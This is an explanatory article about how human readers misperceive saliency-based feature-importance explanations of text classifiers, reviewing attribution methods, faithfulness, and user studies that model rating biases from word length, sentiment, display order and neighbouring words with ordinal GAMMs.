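# Correcting how people misread feature-importance explanations: adjusted saliency scores, heatmaps and bar charts

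## What feature-importance explanations show and what readers take from them

A feature-importance explanation gives each part of an input a number that measures how much that part counted towards a machine-learning model's output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the entries on a loan application or the words of a text. If a model classes a restaurant review as positive, for example, every word of the review gets a number, and a high number means that the word strongly influenced the decision. Most people see these numbers only as coloured backgrounds behind the words or as a row of bars.

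Developers use these explanations to find faults in a model, and the people who work with a model use them to decide how far to rely on it. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used a model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. They coloured the words of each question by importance. Most of the strongly coloured words made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But the name "charles" pushed the model towards a yes-or-no answer, which no rule of English supports.

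A developer can only catch a fault like that by reading the scores correctly from the colours. Research on explanations of text had mostly assumed that people do. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* and found that people judged some words more important than others with the same score, partly because of superficial properties such as the number of letters.

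### Attribution scores

Suppose an input consists of *n* words, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). An explanation method is a function that takes these words, together with the model, and returns *n* numbers, *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). The number *a*ᵢ is the attribution score of the word *x*ᵢ. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can also be punctuation marks or fragments of words.)

This definition leaves open what "counted towards the output" means, and the meaning differs between methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several families of methods. Some delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes, some fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input, and some use the internal weights that direct a network's "attention". Researchers have recently adapted such methods to language models that generate text token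 by token. The experiments on how people read importance scores used scores from two methods.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input. For text, the baseline is usually an input whose word representations are all zeros. Along the line, the method adds up how sensitive the output is to each word. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and for the baseline.

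*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the prediction expected when no words are known, reveals the words one at a time, and records how much each one shifts the expected prediction. The shift can depend on the order in which the words are revealed, so a word's score is its average shift over all possible orders.

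A score depends on how its method defines importance, so the two methods can disagree even on a simple function. For example, a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where the first number is always the smaller, so it gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The Shapley approach changes the numbers one at a time, and the output rises only at the second change. Each number comes second in half of the orders, so each scores ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

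Raw scores also have no convenient range, and some are negative, so a designer has to rescale them before using them to colour words. A word's saliency is its attribution score as displayed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in their data, so that the scores would use the full range of colour. A saliency of 1 therefore meant that a word had the highest score in the whole collection of sentences, not that it alone had determined the output.

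### The same scores as a heatmap and as a bar chart

The sentences Schuff and colleagues showed to participants included "Great Service, Thanks Don." Suppose a model classifies it as positive, and the saliencies (invented for illustration) are 0.75 for "Great", 0.25 for "Service", 0 for the comma, 0.5 for "Thanks", 0.5 for "Don" and 1 for the full stop.

A heatmap puts a colour behind each word. In this sketch, shading above the words stands in for the colour behind them:

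```
▓▓▓▓▓  ░░░░░░░     ▒▒▒▒▒▒  ▒▒▒  █
Great  Service  ,  Thanks  Don  .
```

A bar chart shows the same six numbers as heights, apart from the text:

```
1.00 |                                 █
0.75 |   █                             █
0.50 |   █                  █      █   █
0.25 |   █       █          █      █   █
0.00 +----------------------------------
       Great  Service  ,  Thanks  Don  .
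```

The heatmap shows saliency through colour saturation. Designers often describe a colour with numbers for its hue (red, green, blue and so on), its saturation (how far it is from grey or white) and its value (how bright it is). Schuff and colleagues kept the hue at red and the value at its maximum, and set the saturation equal to the saliency. A word with a saliency of 0 therefore has a white background, a word with a saliency of 1 has a pure red one, and words in between have a shade of pink. "Thanks" and "Don" have exactly the same pink behind them.

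In the heatmap, the six letters of "Thanks" cover twice the area of the three letters of "Don", because Schuff and colleagues used a typeface in which every letter has the same width. The bar chart gives the two words identical bars. It also has a visible bottom and top, which stand for 0 and 1, whereas someone looking at a pink word has to judge from memory, or from the other words, how red the reddest possible background would be. However, only the heatmap puts the score and the word in the same place. Jacovi and colleagues say heatmaps are the more common format in research on language.

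### Faithful scores, accurate reading and understanding

A feature-importance explanation can be judged by how faithful it is to the model, how accurately readers take in its scores, or how well they understand the model afterwards. In practice, an explanation can do well on one of these and poorly on another, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input mattered more than others, and such claims can be tested. A common test is to erase the high-scoring words and see whether the output changes. In the example, the full stop has a saliency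 of 1 and "Great" has 0.75. If erasing the full stop made no difference and erasing "Great" turned the verdict negative, that would be strong evidence that the scores are unfaithful.

Erasure can also mislead, because a sentence with a hole in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a formal definition with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, and the model's training must have covered that kind of intervention. If the intervention is to mask words, for instance, the training data must have included masked text. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They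 prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

User studies will not settle whether a heatmap reflects how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany correct answers, but the heatmaps would not show how the model reached its answers. They also call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). A judge who trusts a persuasive but false account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no account.

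Whether someone reads an explanation accurately is separate from whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that its scores are true of the model. In the heatmap of "Great Service, Thanks Don.", the words "Thanks" and "Don" both have a saliency of 0.5, so someone who concludes that "Thanks" mattered more to the model has misread the heatmap, even if the scores themselves are wrong. Schuff and colleagues make this distinction explicit, noting that people can misunderstand even an entirely faithful explanation. It also shaped their main experiment, in which they gave words random saliencies and asked people to rate how important a word had been to the model. Random scores don't reflect the model, so any distortion in the ratings must come from how people read them. A better display helps readers recover the scores shown, but it doesn't correct scores that are wrong.

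Understanding the model is a harder goal. A reader might recover all six numbers and still not know what the model would output for "Terrible Service, Thanks Don." Part of the reason is that one score per word leaves out how words work together. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The important feature is that the name "Rodney" occurs in both, which no single word's score can express.

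Researchers usually test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict what it will do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, ran such a test with 200 people and a model that classified the sentiment of sentences. People felt better able to predict the model with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on how many of their predictions were correct.

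### Why a reader might misread a plain display

Schuff and colleagues began with three suspicions about how people could misread even a display that shows only how much each word mattered. They chose which properties of words and sentences to test based on these suspicions.

One source of misreading is readers' own beliefs about what should matter. People tend to reason about a model as if it thought the way they do (anthropomorphic bias), and they more readily accept conclusions they already find believable (belief bias). A person judging whether "Great Service, Thanks Don." is positive would look at "Great" and ignore the full stop. If the full stop is highlighted in bright red, the same person may decide that it cannot really have been so important and discount it. This habit would be a problem for a developer, because the surprising scores are the ones that expose faults, and someone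 who discounts names would have missed "charles".

Readers' familiarity with highlighted text may add to the problem. People highlight passages to memorise them, to summarise a page or to flag something surprising. Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers of a heatmap may likewise wonder who marked the text and why, and interpret the colours based on their answer.

Visual perception may also mislead readers. The larger patch of pink behind "Thanks" could make the word look more important than "Don", even to a reader with no opinion about either. A word's surroundings could matter too. Jacovi and colleagues ask whether, in "New York", where each word has its own score, the colour behind "New" affects how important "York" seems. Such an effect may not be purely visual, because readers also know that the two words form one name.

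Finally, readings may change with practice. A person looking at their first heatmap doesn't yet know how pale or red the backgrounds will get, so they may hesitate to call anything very important. By the hundredth, they have seen the whole range. Schuff and colleagues gave participants no practice round so that any such change would show up in the data. They point out that if readings settle after a while, anyone auditing a model should look at enough examples to get past the unsettled stage.

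The three suspicions are easier to tell apart in theory than in data. An experiment can establish that readers give long words higher ratings than short ones at the same saliency. But attributing the difference to the coloured area is an interpretation that needs a further test, such as a display in which the area does not depend on word length.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaces the heatmap with a bar chart, which leaves the scores unchanged and gives every word the same space to show them in. The second, colour correction, keeps the heatmap but adjusts the scores that go into it. A statistical model of earlier readers' ratings predicts which words people will overrate or underrate. The correction then makes the colour paler behind words likely to be overrated and stronger behind words likely to be underrated. "Thanks" and "Don" might then appear in two different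 pinks so that they seem equally important. The corrected colours no longer match the scores that the explanation method computed, so someone who would have read the original heatmap accurately will read the corrected one less accurately. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how well the statistical model predicts misreadings by people it has no data on.

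## Defining and measuring over- and under-perception

No rating of importance is correct in itself, which Schuff and colleagues describe as a key challenge for their analysis. Suppose someone looks at the heatmap of "Great Service, Thanks Don." and rates the importance of "Thanks" at 5 out of 7. The word has a saliency of 0.5, the middle of the range, but that doesn't make 5 too high just because the middle rating is 4. Nobody told the participants in these experiments how to turn colours into ratings, and a generous rater might mean the same by a 5 as a cautious one means by a 3.

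Researchers can still compare one rating with another. If people consistently rate "Thanks" higher than "Don", even though both have a saliency of 0.5, something other than saliency must explain the difference. Schuff and colleagues therefore define over- and under-perception as a difference in ratings between two contexts with the same saliency.

### The bias score

The definition starts from a function, *u*(*s*, *x*), that predicts how important people will say a word was, given its saliency *s* and a list *x* of nine other properties. Six of these describe the word: its length, frequency, sentiment, capitalisation, grammatical role and position in the sentence. The other three are the sentence's length, the display index (the sentence's place in the series a participant sees) and the saliency rank (the word's rank by saliency within its sentence).

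To find the bias for a word, Schuff and colleagues make two predictions and subtract one from the other:

```
p     = u(s, x)         the word in its actual context
p_ref = u(s, x_ref)     the same saliency in the reference context
b     = p − p_ref       the bias score
```

Suppose a five-letter word in a four-word sentence has a saliency of 0.7, and the reference context is a three-letter word in a six-word sentence with the same saliency. If the statistical model predicts that people will rate the actual word higher than the reference word, *b* is positive and the word is over-perceived. If it predicts a lower rating, *b* is negative and the word is under-perceived. If *b* is zero, the model predicts the same rating for both.

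Whether a word counts as over- or under-perceived depends on the reference context, so Schuff and colleagues chose one with a moderate predicted importance. They point out that if the reference were an eight-letter word standing alone, most other words would count as under-perceived, because the predicted importance of such a word is very high.

However, the choice of reference doesn't affect the difference in bias scores between two words with the same saliency. "Thanks" and "Don" have the same *p_ref*, which cancels when one bias score is subtracted from the other, so their bias scores differ by exactly as much as their predicted ratings.

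The bias score is also a prediction based only on the properties in *x*. It leaves out, for example, the colours of neighbouring words, which Jacovi and colleagues later found also matter. A bias score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that people will perceive a word's importance accurately.

### How Schuff and colleagues collected ratings

The function *u* has to come from data on how people actually rate words. Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them that an AI system was judging the sentiment of reviews. Each participant then went through the same steps:

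1. The participant saw a sentence from a review as a heatmap.
2. Below it was a question about one randomly chosen word, such as "Don": "How important (1-7) do you think the word "Don" was to the model?"
3. The participant chose a number from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important") and could add a comment.
4. The next sentence appeared, until the participant had rated one word in each of 150 sentences.

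This produced 7,500 ratings. Everyone saw the same 150 sentences, but in a different random order, so that the effect of practice would not be confused with the effect of particular sentences.

Schuff and colleagues asked participants about only one word per sentence, because a person who has just rated "Great" might rate "Service" by comparison with it. Asking about one word also let each participant see more sentences in the same time.

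The sentences came from a public collection in which linguists have marked the grammatical role of every word. Schuff and colleagues left out sentences that repeated a word, because the question would have been ambiguous, and sentences that were unusually long for the collection.

Crowdworkers are paid per task and can earn money faster by clicking at random, so Schuff and colleagues hid three trap sentences among the last two thirds of the real ones, where attention was most likely to lapse. They replaced the one participant who failed all three. Everyone else passed every trap. They also discarded 50 ratings that took a minute or more and 8 ratings of words with 20 or more characters, which left 7,442 for analysis.

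Jacovi and colleagues used the same question for their follow-up, with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking system. They excluded 12 of their first 76 participants for failing attention checks, even though they had only admitted workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks. Such checks evidently matter, but passing them doesn't prove that the remaining participants read the displays as carefully as a developer or a doctor would. Jacovi and colleagues call their study only a "proof of existence" that context can influence lay readers.

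### What random saliencies gain and lose

Schuff and colleagues drew new random saliencies for each participant in the main experiment, so two people looking at the same sentence saw different heatmaps.

With real scores, it would have been hard to separate the effect of a colour from the effect of the word it highlights. A working sentiment model will often give a high score to a word like "amazing". If people then rate "amazing" as very important, they may be reading the colour, or they may think that "amazing" ought to matter. Random saliencies make the colour independent of the word, so a full stop is as likely to be bright red as "amazing" is. They also cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the data include enough pale sentiment words and red punctuation. Schuff and colleagues add that an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning even when that reasoning makes no sense, so a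 nonsensical heatmap is a fair test of how people read heatmaps.

Saliency and saliency rank remain closely related even with randomisation, because a word with a high saliency usually also has one of the highest saliencies in its sentence. The statistical analysis therefore has to separate the two.

Random saliencies lack the patterns of real scores, and people may read a patterned heatmap differently. Jacovi and colleagues ran their experiment once with random saliencies and once with SHAP values, and some effects of neighbouring words differed between the two. They suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. But the SHAP experiment also had fewer participants (36, against 64), so an effect that appeared only with random saliencies may have been too small to detect in the SHAP experiment.

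People who repeatedly see full stops coloured bright red may also discount the colours and rely on their own opinion more than users of a real system would. Schuff and colleagues did not measure this, but they ran a further study with integrated gradients to see which effects also appeared with real scores.

### From a straight line to an ordinal GAMM

The ratings alone don't give a bias score, because the words differ in length, sentiment and position all at once, and different people rated them. Schuff and colleagues separated these influences with an ordinal generalised additive mixed model (ordinal GAMM), which can be understood as a simple regression with three changes.

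The simple version is a linear model, which adds up a fixed contribution from each property. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

rating = 1 + 5 × saliency + 0.05 × number of letters + noise

At a saliency of 0.5, the predicted rating is 3.8 for "Thanks" and 3.65 for "Don". The three extra letters add 0.15, which is a bias as defined above.

**Differences between people.** A linear model treats all 7,500 ratings as if they came from separate people, but each participant supplied 150 of them. A *mixed* model gives each participant a personal starting point, which is higher for generous raters. Schuff and colleagues also gave each participant a personal slope for saliency, because a deeper red may raise one person's ratings more than another's. They did the same for each sentence. Participants differed strongly in both starting point and slope. Sentences did not differ significantly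 once the model accounted for the listed properties.

In a linear model, the tenth letter of a word adds as much to the predicted rating as the second. An *additive* model replaces "0.05 × number of letters" with a smooth curve, *f*(number of letters), which is estimated from the data and might rise at first and then level off or fall. The fitting procedure favours curves that come close to the ratings and penalises unnecessary bends. Baayen and Linke, in *An introduction to the generalized additive model*, warn that fitting a straight line to a curved relationship gives inaccurate predictions and can make significance tests unreliable.

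Schuff and colleagues also included a term for each of the 28 pairs of numerical properties, in case the effect of one depends on the other. For example, length might matter more for bright words than for pale ones. Jacovi and colleagues left these terms out of their own analysis because including them made the model unstable, which is a reason for some caution about predictions for unusual combinations of properties.

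**Ratings as ordered categories.** The difference in perceived importance between ratings of 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 2 and 3. An *ordinal* model allows for unequal steps by treating each rating as reflecting an impression of importance on a continuous latent scale, which thresholds divide into seven categories. For example, a person gives a 4 if their impression falls between the third and fourth thresholds. The model estimates the thresholds from the data along with the curves.

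The prediction for a word is a point *μ* on this scale, the sum of all the curves and personal effects. The impression on a particular occasion scatters around *μ*. If α₁ to α₆ are the six thresholds, the probability of rating *r* is

Pr(rating = *r*) = *F*(α*ᵣ* − *μ*) − *F*(α*ᵣ*₋₁ − *μ*), where *F*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ / (1 + *e*ᶻ).

The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. Only the differences between *μ* and the thresholds matter, so adding the same amount to *μ* and every threshold would change nothing. One threshold therefore has to be fixed by convention, and the R Project's manual for the software sets the first at −1.

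Ordinal models are more complicated, but they can predict ratings more accurately. *Ordinal GAMMs* (Baayen and Divjak, 2017) analysed Polish speakers' ratings of how natural sentences sounded on a five-point scale. The ordinal model predicted the right rating for 36.5% of responses, compared with about 28.9% for a model that treated the ratings as ordinary whole numbers. Even the ordinal model was wrong for most responses, so a model like this is better at describing average tendencies than at predicting one person's answer.

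To calculate the bias score, Schuff and colleagues need a prediction that isn't specific to one participant. They calculate *μ* for every combination of the 50 participants and 150 sentences and take the average, which is *p* or *p_ref*. Bias scores are therefore differences on the latent scale rather than in rating points.

### How to read a flat curve

Schuff and colleagues report an effective degree of freedom (edf) for every curve, which measures how complicated its shape is. A value close to 1 means that the curve is nearly a straight line, and higher values mean more bends, according to QCBS's statistics tutorial *GAM with multiple smooth terms*. In the English experiment, the curve for saliency had an edf of 12.1, so it was far from straight.

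The effective degrees of freedom (edf) for a word's position in the sentence was 0.0005. A value near zero means that the curve is flat, so moving the word barely changes the predicted rating. Ordinary smoothing would not produce such a value, because it penalises only bends, and a sloping straight line has none. Schuff and colleagues added a second penalty on the straight part of the curve, which shrinks the whole curve to zero and removes the property from the model if the data don't support even a slope.

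A near-zero edf is therefore a convenient sign that a bias is absent. However, the edf describes the shape of an effect, not its size, so an edf of 1 could mean a steep line or a shallow one. A property with a flat curve can also still affect ratings by changing the effect of another property. Word frequency had an edf of 0.001 on its own, but the term combining it with word length was highly significant, so frequency changed how length affected the ratings even though it made no difference on average.

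### A bias that leaves the most likely rating unchanged

The thresholds in the English experiment were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. Suppose that the predicted importance of a word is *p* = 4.1 and that the same saliency in the reference context would give *p_ref* = 3.5. The bias score is 0.6, so the word is over-perceived. But both predictions lie between 3.29 and 5.15, which is the range for a rating of 4. The formula above gives the probability of every rating:

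| Rating | Range on the latent scale | Reference context (3.5) | Actual context (4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to −1 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | −1 to 1.31 | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 1.31 to 3.29 | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3.29 to 5.15 | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| 5 | 5.15 to 7.1 | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| 6 | 7.1 to 9.22 | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 7 | above 9.22 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

A rating of 4 is the most likely answer in both contexts, so comparing only the most likely answers would miss the bias. The chance of a 5 or more rises from 16% to 26%, the chance of a 3 or less falls from 45% to 31%, and the average rating rises from about 3.6 to 3.9.

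A much smaller bias can change the most likely rating if it crosses a threshold. With *p_ref* = 5.1 and *p* = 5.2, the bias score is 0.1, but the most likely rating goes from 4 to 5. The number of ratings that flip is therefore a poor measure of how strong a bias is.

The bias score has a more stable meaning because a score of *b* multiplies the odds of a rating above any threshold by the same factor, *e*ᵇ. For example, a score of 0.6 multiplies both the odds of a rating above 2 and the odds of a rating above 6 by about 1.8.

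Bias scores from different experiments are harder to compare because each experiment has its own thresholds. In the later study with integrated gradients, a prediction of 4.1 would fall in the range for a rating of 5, not 4. The thresholds in that study are also closer together, so a score of 0.6 covers a larger part of a category.

### Three meanings of "better calibrated"

Schuff and colleagues conclude that their remedies lead to a "better-calibrated understanding" of explanations. That phrase could mean several things, and their rating method tests some of them better than others.

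In one sense, a correction works if irrelevant properties, such as word length, no longer affect people's ratings. "Thanks" and "Don" should then get the same rating when they have the same saliency. The rating method tests this directly, because the curves and bias scores describe how ratings change with these properties when saliency stays the same.

Better calibration could also mean that people recover the score more accurately. A reader who sees a saliency of 0.5 should judge it to be about halfway up the scale. Anyone who did this perfectly would also be unaffected by word length, but people can be unbiased without reading the scores accurately. For example, a participant who rated every word 4 would show no bias but would have learned nothing from the colours. A correction that made the display harder to read could therefore reduce the measured biases while making the explanation less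 useful.

The ratings provide some protection against that mistake. In the English experiment, saliency had by far the largest effect on the ratings, which rose steadily with it except near the very top of the scale. So people clearly noticed which words had stronger colours. But the ratings can't show whether people read a score of 0.5 as 0.5, because no one knows which rating that should produce. In a direct test, people would estimate the score itself, for example by setting a slider between 0 and 1.

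The most ambitious meaning is that people form correct expectations of the model, such as what it would do if a word changed. The experiments with random saliencies can't test this because they involved no model. An experiment with real attribution scores would also need a prediction test like the one Schuff, Adel and Vu ran.

### Do the ratings show what people saw or what they believed?

Participants rated how important they *thought* a word was to the model. A participant could see a bright red background clearly and still give the word a low rating. A critic could therefore object that the experiment measured people's opinions about language rather than their perception of the display.

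Some participants' comments support this objection. One participant gave a 3 to the full stop in "Room was amazing." because they didn't see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This person had noticed the colour but decided not to believe it. The overall ratings also support the objection, since words with a strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same saliency. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people replaced a hard question (what mattered to the model?) with an easier one (what would matter to me?), which psychologists call attribute substitution.

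Other participants went by the colour rather than their own opinion. One, shown the single word "best" on a pale background, commented that the only word in a sentence ought to be important, but rated it 2 because the colour was so light. Another gave a 7 to a word in "Great Place!" because the instructions had said that redder words had more influence, and this one was "pretty red". These comments were voluntary, and Schuff and colleagues published only a selection, so we can't tell from them how common each approach was. But saliency had the dominant effect on the ratings, which is hard to explain if people were mainly reporting their own views.

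The objection is right that the ratings mix perception with belief. "Over-perception" and "under-perception" describe a difference in what people report, which can come from how they see the explanation, how they judge the word or how they use the rating scale. The ratings are still useful because, for a developer looking for faults, dismissing a red full stop may be as bad as failing to see its colour.

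The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. A bar chart can remove differences in coloured area, but it gives readers no reason to believe a surprising score. A deeper red might not have convinced the participant who already knew that the full stop was red. To separate the two causes, an experiment could ask one group how high the displayed score is and another group how important the word was to the model. If word length affected both answers but sentiment affected only the second, that would be good evidence that the word-length bias is visual and the sentiment bias comes from belief. Neither Schuff and colleagues nor Jacovi and colleagues asked about the displayed score.

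## Which properties of words and displays distort perceived importance

Apart from saliency, word length is the only property that affected people's ratings of plain heatmaps in every experiment. Other distortions, such as a rise in ratings with practice, appeared in only some experiments. Schuff and colleagues ran three experiments and Jacovi and colleagues ran two, so we can compare results across languages, tasks and kinds of score.

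The first experiment, described above, showed 50 people sentences from English reviews with random saliencies. In the second, Schuff and colleagues collected 3,750 ratings from 25 German speakers. The saliencies were again random, but the sentences were longer and participants believed the AI system was checking facts. The third experiment returned to English reviews and used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Its 60 participants each saw 150 sentences, but only 50 of them as plain heatmaps, which makes 3,000 ratings for that display. Jacovi and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking system, with random saliencies for 64 people and SHAP values for another 36.

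The table gives each property's p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the property had no effect. A tick marks p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Property | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 |
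| Word length | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 |
| Display index | ✓ 0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 | 0.26 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 |
| Grammatical role | 0.24 | ✓ <0.0001 | 0.34 | ✓ <0.0001 | ✓ <0.0001 |
| Saliency rank | ✓ <0.0001 | 0.70 | ✓ 0.0002 | 0.12 | ✓ 0.002 |
| Sentence length | ✓ 0.0001 | ✓ 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Capitalisation | 0.16 | ✓ 0.0005 | 0.43 | ✓ 0.042 | 0.71 |
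| Sentiment | ✓ 0.0065 | not tested | 0.063 | not tested | not tested |
| Word frequency | 0.11 | 0.28 | ✓ <0.0001 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Word position | 0.79 | ✓ 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Jacovi and colleagues write that capitalisation affected ratings with both random saliencies and SHAP values. But they report a p-value of 0.71 for SHAP, so the SHAP column has no tick for capitalisation.

The table contains 42 tests of properties other than saliency, and about two of them would fall below 0.05 by chance. An isolated result like the 0.042 for capitalisation is therefore weak evidence. A missing tick doesn't prove that a property has no effect, especially in the smaller experiments.

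### Longer words and later sentences

In the first English experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they rose up to about fifteen letters and then levelled off. Jacovi and colleagues published test statistics for word length but no curve, so we know that length affected ratings in their experiments but not whether ratings fell for very long words.

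Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise in perceived importance with word length to the larger coloured area behind longer words. But area can't explain the fall for long words, because a twelve-letter word has a larger box than an eight-letter one. The effect of length also depended on the word's saliency, its frequency and the sentence's position in the display order. The fall for long words became steeper until about the 55th sentence and then weakened. Growing familiarity with the colours might explain the weakening, but the earlier steepening remains unexplained. The two languages may differ because German words are longer overall and German forms compounds differently, so a fifteen-letter word is less unusual in German.

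People may give one-character tokens low ratings because most of them are punctuation marks, which seem irrelevant, rather than because their boxes are small. The statistical model includes grammatical role, with punctuation as its own category, but it can't easily separate the effect of punctuation from that of length when the two nearly coincide. However, the effect of word length disappeared when Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars, and an effect caused by beliefs about punctuation should have remained.

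Ratings also rose over the session. In English they rose almost linearly and had not levelled off after 150 sentences, whereas in German they levelled off about halfway through. People may rate cautiously until they have seen the full range of colours. Schuff and colleagues think the German speakers got past this stage sooner because their longer sentences showed them more coloured words.

The experiment with integrated gradients did not confirm the effect of practice, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. It had fewer ratings of plain heatmaps, and everyone saw the sentences in the same order, so an effect of practice would have been hard to tell apart from an effect of the sentences that came late in the series.

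### The other colours in the sentence

In both the English and the German experiments with random saliencies, people rated words lower in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer sentence usually contains a wider range of colours, which discourages very high ratings. With random saliencies, the gap between the palest and the reddest word is on average a third of the scale in a two-word sentence and about four fifths in a ten-word sentence. A medium pink may therefore stand out more in the shorter sentence. The effect of sentence length did not appear in the other three experiments.

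Saliency rank had a similar effect. In the first English experiment, participants rated a word with a given saliency higher when the other words in its sentence were less red. Some explained that they were ranking the colours. One counted four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be "the third darkest".

The effect of rank also appeared with integrated gradients and with SHAP values, but not in the German experiment or with random saliencies on Wikipedia sentences. Sentence length may be the reason. In a four-word sentence with random saliencies, a word with a saliency of 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of being the reddest and the same chance of being the palest. In a twenty-word sentence, it almost always ranks near the middle. Saliency nearly determines rank in such long sentences, so a statistical model can hardly separate their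 effects. Real scores are less evenly spread, so words with the same saliency can have different ranks even in long sentences.

Some people also seemed to treat a white background as categorically different from a very pale one. One participant rated a full stop 1 because it had "no color code around it at all". The saliency scale has no such boundary between very low scores and zero. Schuff and colleagues note that this could matter when a display has to show very small influences.

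### What readers think should matter

The effect of sentiment is the clearest sign that people mix their own judgement into the ratings. In the first English experiment, ratings were lowest for slightly positive words and rose as words became more negative or more positive. At the same saliency, a word like "terrible" or "great" therefore seemed more important than a neutral word like "service". This fits the attribute substitution described earlier.

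The evidence for a sentiment effect was weaker with integrated gradients (p = 0.063). A real sentiment model tends to give emotional words high scores, so it is harder to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of its meaning.

A word's grammatical role strongly affected its perceived importance in the three experiments where the supposed task was to check facts, but had no significant effect in the other two, where the task was to judge sentiment. In German, time expressions such as "today" and number words such as "one" had the highest estimates. At the same saliency, the odds of receiving a rating above any given threshold were about four times as high for a number word as for a punctuation mark, and about five and a half times as high for a time expression.

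Schuff and colleagues suggest that details like numbers and times matter more for deciding whether a statement is true than whether it is positive. The later Wikipedia experiments fit that suggestion. However, the fact-checking experiments also used different kinds of text from the sentiment experiments, so the supposed task is not the only possible cause.

In German, a capital first letter multiplied the odds of a higher importance rating by about 1.5. The estimate for words entirely in capitals was much larger but very imprecise, with a standard error half as large as the estimate. German capitalises every noun, so the first-letter effect could come from how the words look or from a belief that nouns matter.

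Word position and word frequency each had a significant effect of their own in only one of the five experiments. Schuff and colleagues tested position because people tend to look at the centre of a picture, and they wondered whether words in the middle of a sentence would seem more important. Position had an effect of its own in German, and in the first English experiment its effect depended on sentence length (p = 0.0067).

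### How neighbouring words affect a rating

A heatmap colours each word separately, but people read words as parts of phrases. In the first English experiment, one participant was rating the word "it" at the end of "took care of it". The participant remarked that "it" means nothing outside the phrase. But because the gaps between words had no colour, the participant concluded that the AI was judging "it" on its own, and rated the word 7.

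Jacovi and colleagues tested whether a word's rating depends on the colours of the words next to it. They chose Wikipedia sentences because these contain many names and set phrases. In "headquartered in New York since its IPO", for example, "York" belongs to the same phrase as its left neighbour, "New", but not its right neighbour, "since".

Jacovi and colleagues counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they met both a grammatical and a statistical test. The words had to be grouped together at the lowest level of a tree diagram, which groups the words of a sentence into larger and larger units. The pair also had to be in the top eighth on a measure of how strongly two words tend to occur together, calculated from 7 million Wikipedia sentences. Either test alone would let in poor examples, such as "the city" for the grammatical test and "footballer who" for the statistical one.

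Jacovi and colleagues then added four estimates to the ordinal GAMM, for the effects of left and right neighbours inside and outside a phrase. Each estimate could vary with the rated word's saliency and with how much redder or paler the neighbour was. They left out ratings of the first and last words of a sentence because those words lack a neighbour on one side.

With random saliencies, neighbouring words affected a word's importance rating in two opposite ways. *Assimilation* moved the rating towards the neighbour's colour. It occurred with left neighbours in the same phrase, but only when the rated word had a moderate saliency (0.25 to 0.75). For example, a medium-pink "York" would seem more important after a bright red "New" than after a pale one. *Contrast* moved the rating away from the neighbour's colour. It occurred with unrelated words on either side, so a bright red "since" next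 to "York" would make "York" seem less important. Right neighbours in the same phrase had no detectable effect.

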